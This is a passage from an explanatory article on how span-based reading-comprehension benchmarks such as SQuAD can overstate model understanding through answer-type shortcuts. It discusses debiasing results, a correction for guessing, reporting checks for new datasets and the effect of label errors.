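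### Less bias and better scores are different things

The team that introduced prediction bias also tried three debiasing methods on BERT-base, again dividing SQuAD questions by the number of suitable entities. Resampling repeats questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. Learned-Mixin trains the main model together with a bias model, so the main model concentrates on what the bias model gets wrong. Confidence regularization makes the training probabilities less certain, as in the method above. The last three columns show the change in F1 on other datasets. AdversarialQA consists of questions collected specifically to defeat models.

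| Method | Prediction bias | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.5 | (67.8%) | (46.1%) | (29.8%) |
| Resampling | 1.6 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Learned-Mixin | 0.0 | −9.5 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Confidence regularization | 2.4 | +5.9 | +2.0 | −1.0 |

Learned-Mixin removed the measured bias but made BERT worse on all three datasets. It lowered exact match on the harder group of SQuAD questions from 78.6% to 75.6%. The gap between the two groups closed because BERT's score fell even more on the easier group, not because BERT got better at choosing between names. Confidence regularization barely changed the bias but produced the largest gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

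One explanation is that the same shortcut also helps on other datasets. The team trained RoBERTa-large on different datasets and measured its bias on SQuAD, which was 5.4 points after training on Natural Questions, 3.9 after TriviaQA, and 0.9 after SQuAD itself. A model could therefore do better on Natural Questions or TriviaQA while relying more on entity types. Training on AdversarialQA produced no measurable bias, which suggests that questions written to defeat a model can discourage the shortcut.

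Štefánik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by ranking their ten models twice, once by how little they relied on a shortcut and once by their scores on a dataset. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the entity shortcut, tau was 0.49 with ordinary SQuAD scores, 0.54 with NewsQA and 0.20 with Natural Questions. A model's score on an unfamiliar dataset can therefore be a worse guide to how much it relies on this shortcut than its score on the benchmark it trained on.

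### Debiasing in 2026

In *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, Wang and Lee (2026) applied Wu and colleagues' method to ELECTRA-small. They tested it on SQuAD and on Jia and Liang's two distractor tests, AddSent and AddOneSent. The table shows exact-match scores.

| Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on SQuAD | 78.1% | 52.8% | 62.5% |
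| Debiased, on SQuAD | 79.0% | 53.5% | 63.1% |
| Debiased, on five datasets | 79.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |

The largest gain by either measure was 2.6 points of F1 on AddSent, from 59.4% to 62.0%, after debiasing and training on five datasets. Debiasing on SQuAD alone raised exact match on AddSent by only 0.7 points. The rest of the improvement came after Wang and Lee added more training data, and they don't report results for a model trained on all five datasets without debiasing. The debiased model trained on five datasets still scored about 25 points lower on AddSent than on SQuAD.

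This small effect is not surprising, because Wu and colleagues found that only 3.4% of SQuAD questions could be solved by all four of their bias models. If Wang and Lee combined the weights in the same way, debiasing did not change the weights of the other 96.6% of SQuAD's training questions.

Wang and Lee also sorted 100 of the original model's errors on the two altered tests by type and checked how many the improved model corrected. It fixed 4 of 61 errors they attributed to word matching, 3 of 25 involving numbers and none of 14 involving entities. They warn that the sample is small. If the true correction rate were 7% for every type of error, a group of 14 would contain no corrections about 36% of the time.

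Wang and Lee's categories don't isolate type matching either. In one entity error, the model answered "hamster" when asked which position Von Miller plays. The added sentence says that Otto Baker plays "the position of hamster", so the model confused two people. When the model answered "Chicago" to a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, Wang and Lee counted it as a word-matching error, although Chicago is also the right type of answer.

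## What a span-based score can show about comprehension

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the ability that its makers say it measures. The case against treating span-based scores as a measure of comprehension runs as follows:

1. Many questions have few candidates in the passage.
2. A system can answer those questions without the understanding that they should test.
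3. A score that includes them therefore overstates the system's comprehension.

### Testing the argument step by step

Researchers cannot easily tell how many questions have few candidates. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* reports a hand count suggesting that about a fifth of SQuAD's questions have only one, but the count covered 60 questions. Programs can count candidates for thousands of questions, but only where a tagger recognises the answer. Rondeau and Hazen's tagger classed 59% of SQuAD's answers as something other than named entities, and researchers have no agreed way to count the candidates for a question whose answer is a phrase such as "to avoid trivialization". For these questions, Rondeau and Hazen used the number of words in the passage instead, while *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* leaves them out. The evidence for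 few candidates therefore covers only names, dates and numbers.

Some of these questions clearly don't require the intended understanding. Lai and colleagues give the example of a question about when *Scholastic* magazine came out. Answering it is meant to require connecting "come out" with "begun" and recognising the "one-page journal" as the magazine, but a program can answer it without either step because September 1876 is the only date in the passage.

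Other cases depend on what counts as a candidate. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, discuss a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower, goes down a wall, wanders off and enters a forest. They suggest that a reader might answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" just by looking for a place. But the tower and the wall are arguably places too, and if they count, the reader has to work out where she went after leaving them.

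Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the system would have missed some of these questions if the passage had contained more candidates. The experiments only partly support this, because people also score lower on passages with more suitable entities, as Štefánik and colleagues found.

### Replies to the argument

Working out what kind of answer a question calls for is part of reading. A system that answers a "who" question with a date has misunderstood the question. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa borrow three levels of comprehension from psychology and place named-entity recognition at the first, the surface structure, which consists of words, phrases and grammar. The second, the textbase, is the set of statements in the text and the local links between them. The third, the situation model, is a coherent picture of what the text describes, which also draws on the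 reader's background knowledge. Type matching is therefore evidence that a system understands some language, but not that it understands the passage's statements about who did what.

People also use answer type as a cue. Someone looking for a date in a long article will scan for digits, and Min and colleagues' graduate students answered most two-step questions without seeing the paragraph that linked the facts. But if the article had two dates instead of one, a person could normally read the sentences to work out which was right. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) point out in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that we can make strong assumptions about what a person must know or do to pass a test, but not about what a program must do.

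So it matters what happens when the cue stops working. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared SQuAD questions by how much their grammar differed from that of the sentence containing the answer. As the difference grew, their logistic regression model did worse, while human scores stayed stable. This suggests that people could manage without similar wording, but it doesn't show how well they manage without a unique answer type.

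A high score on questions that can be answered with a shortcut doesn't prove that a system used the shortcut, because a system that reads the passage would give the same answers. These questions are also less useful for testing comprehension, because they don't distinguish the two kinds of system.

A benchmark might be useful for comparing systems even if it doesn't measure understanding. If type matching added the same number of points to every score, the order of the systems would stay the same, but the differences between them would be smaller than on the questions type matching can't answer. Suppose every system answers 40 of 100 questions by type, and two systems answer 30 and 45 of the other 60. Their overall scores are 70% and 85%, a gap of 15 points, but on the other 60 questions they score 50% and 75%, a gap of 25 points.

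The ranking of systems can change too, if some rely on the shortcut more than others, as Nie and colleagues suspected on Natural Questions. Rankings also depend on how well the training questions match the test questions. Sen and Saffari trained the same version of BERT separately on five datasets and tested each model on all five. On every test set, the model trained on the same dataset scored highest. On NewsQA, for example, the model trained on NewsQA scored 60.1% F1, compared with 41.1% for the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 10.5% for the one trained on TriviaQA.

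Combining benchmarks can help with some of these problems. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability than one, even if each benchmark has faults. Faults that differ between benchmarks, such as labelling mistakes, tend to cancel out, but shared faults remain. Averaging five datasets in which many passages contain only one name of the type the question asks for would give a more precise score with the same weakness. Kearns describes a similar problem with statistical methods that infer common abilities from many benchmark scores, because the "abilities" they find often track the size of the models.

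### What a reading test should measure

Whether an easy question about a name belongs in a test depends on what the test is for. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) begin *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* with the postulate that a person or machine that can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. They consider this sufficient but not necessary, since there may be other ways to show understanding.

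The word "arbitrary" sets a high standard. Gardner and colleagues want questions about how people and things recur through a paragraph, what the text implies, what background knowledge it relies on and what its author is trying to do. They write that most existing datasets require only a basic grasp of entity types and of who did what to whom within a sentence. A high score on those datasets is evidence about only those basic skills, even if every passage contains ten names of the right type.

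They also treat selecting a span as a kind of multiple-choice test with about 100 options, or far fewer if the system can identify the likely ones. To address this, they propose selecting or constructing passages with the number of entities of each type in mind.

Dunietz and colleagues think that test designers should first specify what information a system needs to take from a text for some practical use, and then ask about all of it. They criticize this line of work for starting with difficult questions instead, which they compare to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises look hard in the gym. For stories, they propose asking where people and things are, when events happen, what causes those events and why characters act as they do. Span-based tests cannot cover all of this, because many causes and motives don't appear as a phrase in the passage.

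Researchers tested XLNet, a language model, on 201 new multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams. The wrong options often used words that appeared near the question's words in the story. XLNet had scored 81.75% on RACE itself but answered only 37% of the new questions correctly, compared with 96% for people. Two stories and one model from 2019 are a small sample, and the researchers wrote the options to defeat word matching. Still, the result shows that a high score on one set of questions can reveal little about performance on another set, even when the texts are similar.

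The two approaches treat an easy question such as "Who climbed out of the castle?" differently. Sen and Saffari recommend discarding questions that a program can answer by picking the first named entity. Dunietz and colleagues' argument suggests keeping the question if the fact matters to the story. They point out that question writers already tend to skip facts that seem obvious to people, although a system that misses those facts has not understood the text. Adding a second person to the story who could plausibly have climbed out would keep the fact in the test and make the answer more informative.

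### Correcting a score for guessing

If researchers know how many candidates each question has, they can estimate how much of a score type matching could produce. Suppose a test has 100 questions whose answers are all names, dates or numbers. The passage contains one candidate for 40 questions, two for 30 and three for 30. A program that picks a candidate at random will on average answer this many correctly:

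40 × 1 + 30 × 1/2 + 30 × 1/3 = 65

A system that scores 85 has gained 20 of the 35 points that type matching leaves open, or about 57%. In general, if *S* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *G* the number that guessing would get right on average:

corrected score = (*S* − *G*) / (*N* − *G*)

If the system understands some passages and picks a candidate at random for the others, and if its chance of understanding a passage does not depend on the number of candidates, then the 57% is the share of questions for which it understood what it needed. But a system that understands 85% of the passages and never benefits from a guess would also score 85. The two systems would differ only in how their correct answers are distributed.

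| Candidates | Questions | Understands 57%, guesses the rest | Understands 85%, no lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40.0 (100%) | 34.0 (85%) |
| Two | 30 | 23.6 (79%) | 25.5 (85%) |
| Three | 30 | 21.4 (71%) | 25.5 (85%) |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 85 |

The last column is an extreme case, since even a confused reader will usually name the only person in a passage. Real systems probably fall between the two. The scores for each number of candidates can show where, but the total score cannot.

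The correction also depends on how well the shortcut works. For a system that recognises every candidate, the weakest form of the shortcut is to choose at random. If word matching raises the success rate to two in three on questions with two candidates and one in two on questions with three, the shortcut alone scores 75. The system's 85 then gives a corrected score of 10/25, or 40%. But a system may also miss some names or misidentify the answer type. If these mistakes reduce the shortcut's score to 50, the corrected score rises to 35/50, or 70%.

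Some errors follow a pattern that guessing would not produce. Vendrow and colleagues asked language models which of two events in a passage happened second. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small gave the first event more than 85% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so a system that answered 15% of the questions correctly would score −70% after correction for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro once gave the wrong event after working out the correct order in its written reasoning. The formula would count this as a failure to understand the passage, although the model seems to have lost track of the question.

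The formula also assumes that a perfect reader would score 100%. Dunietz and colleagues instead use human performance as the upper limit. On their story questions, guessing would score 15%, people scored 96% and XLNet scored 37%. XLNet therefore closed 22 of the 81 points between guessing and human performance, or 27%. The researchers had written at least two versions of each question. When they gave credit only if a system answered all versions correctly, the scores were 4% for guessing, 93% for people and 20% for XLNet, which closed 18% of the gap. In the example with 100 questions, using a human score of 95% as the upper limit would raise the corrected score from 57% to 67%.

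Correcting a score also increases its uncertainty. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 2 points in each direction. The correction divides that margin by 0.35, raising it to about 6 points. Because it is also uncertain how well the shortcut works, a range represents the result more accurately than a single corrected score.

### A reporting procedure for new datasets

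Benchmark papers often leave out the information needed for such a check. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, since agreement on articles that two experts reviewed averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a suggestion that the benchmark's design reflected what users want could count as evidence of validity.

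The review covers many kinds of benchmark and does not look at answer types, but one of its recommendations applies directly. Bean and colleagues advise researchers to measure separately any skill that a task requires but that the benchmark isn't supposed to measure. In span-based question answering, recognising names of the right type is such a skill. For a new dataset, the checks could go as follows:

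1. **Define the ability.** State whether the score should reflect, for example, understanding who did what in one sentence or combining facts from several.
2. **Count the candidates.** Apply a fixed rule with a named tagger, and put answers that are not entities in a separate group. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* notes that a rule divides the questions the same way each time, whereas a test with partial questions depends on the model and on chance variation in its training. A hand check of a sample can catch questions that call for a narrower type than the tagger's labels.
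3. **Run a type-only baseline.** Sen and Saffari's program, which picks the first entity that fits the question word, is a simple starting point. A second version should add word matching. Researchers need to score answerable questions separately, so that a program gets no credit for finding nothing.
4. **Report scores by number of candidates.** Human scores on the same questions should appear beside them. If a system scores about 85%, it takes roughly 1,100 questions in each of two groups to measure the difference between them to within 3 points.
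5. **Add minimal pairs.** Include the same question with and without a competing candidate, and a control passage with an added sentence that names nobody suitable.

The pairs need checking too. Lai and colleagues examined a sample from their two sets of paired questions by hand and found that 6 of the 36 answerable questions in the challenging versions did not require the reader to recognise a paraphrase. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa suggest finding such questions by removing the information that a question should depend on and seeing whether people can still answer it.

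Another kind of pair keeps the same passage and changes the question. Gardner and colleagues describe the ROPES dataset, in which crowdworkers turned questions such as "Which city would have more trees?" into "Which city would have fewer trees?" This method could also work for questions answered by names. If a passage says that Tomas Reed sold a clock to Ilse Brandt, "Who sold the clock?" and "Who bought the clock?" have the same answer type and almost the same words. A system that gives the same name both times gets one question right. If researchers give credit only when both answers are correct, as Dunietz and colleagues did with their reworded questions, that system scores zero. A system that picks one of the two names at random each time gets credit for one pair in four on average.

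Small tests like this can reveal clear failures. Ho and colleagues describe one from *CheckList* (2020), a collection of tests for basic language skills. The passage is "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." When asked who is not an actor, a model answered "Mark". Ho and colleagues also complain that reading-comprehension research has too few public test sets for particular shortcuts, so researchers who build minimal pairs should publish them.

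### Label errors near the ceiling

Each of these checks compares a system's answers with reference answers, which can themselves be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues examined 250 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, a dataset that often requires arithmetic or counting. They report problems with up to 30% of the examples, but their counts for SQuAD 2.0 imply 36%, since they removed 86 of its 250 questions as poorly written and corrected the answers to 4 others. Many of the problems came from open-ended questions with more acceptable answers than anyone could list.

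On the original SQuAD 2.0 sample, 24 language models available by early 2025 averaged 56.2 wrong answers, or about 78% correct. On the 164 questions that remained after the revision, they averaged 9.9 wrong answers, or about 94% correct. Vendrow and colleagues attribute 82% of the original errors to the benchmark. That share may be too high, because a model can also misread a passage when the question is bad.

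After the revision, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3 of the 164 questions wrong, while o3-mini got 35 wrong. Researchers can easily miss such failures in a benchmark with many faulty questions, because they may assume that the remaining errors are the benchmark's fault.

Label errors matter most when scores are high, because they then make up a large share of the remaining errors. Suppose 10 of 100 reference answers are wrong. A perfect reader scores 90, so a system that scores 88 may have almost nothing left to learn from the passages. A system that scores 94 must have matched at least four wrong answers, perhaps because it learned the same habits as the people who wrote them. At a score of 50, the same ten errors would affect our judgment of the system much less.

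They can also distort the correction for guessing. In the example above, suppose the ten wrong answers all belong to questions with several candidates, and each wrong answer is one of those candidates. Random choice still scores 65, but a perfect reader now scores only 90. The system's 85 then represents 20 of the 25 points available above chance, or 80% instead of 57%.

Wrong labels may produce the same pattern of scores as the shortcut. Annotators may choose the wrong name more often when a passage contains several of the right type. If they do, even a model that understands the passage will score lower on those questions and appear to be matching types. Human scores on the same questions help separate the two explanations, because people will also lose points to the faulty labels.

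On questions with one candidate, the shortcut can hide a faulty label. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only the questions that at least one model got wrong, which saves time but misses any faulty answer that every model reproduces. Suppose a dataset asks "Who stopped the harbour clock?" about a passage in which a storm stopped it and Ilse Brandt repaired it, and the reference answer is wrongly "Ilse Brandt". If every model returns the only name in the passage, their answers all match the reference and nobody checks the question. An audit should therefore include a random sample of one-candidate questions that every model appeared to answer correctly.
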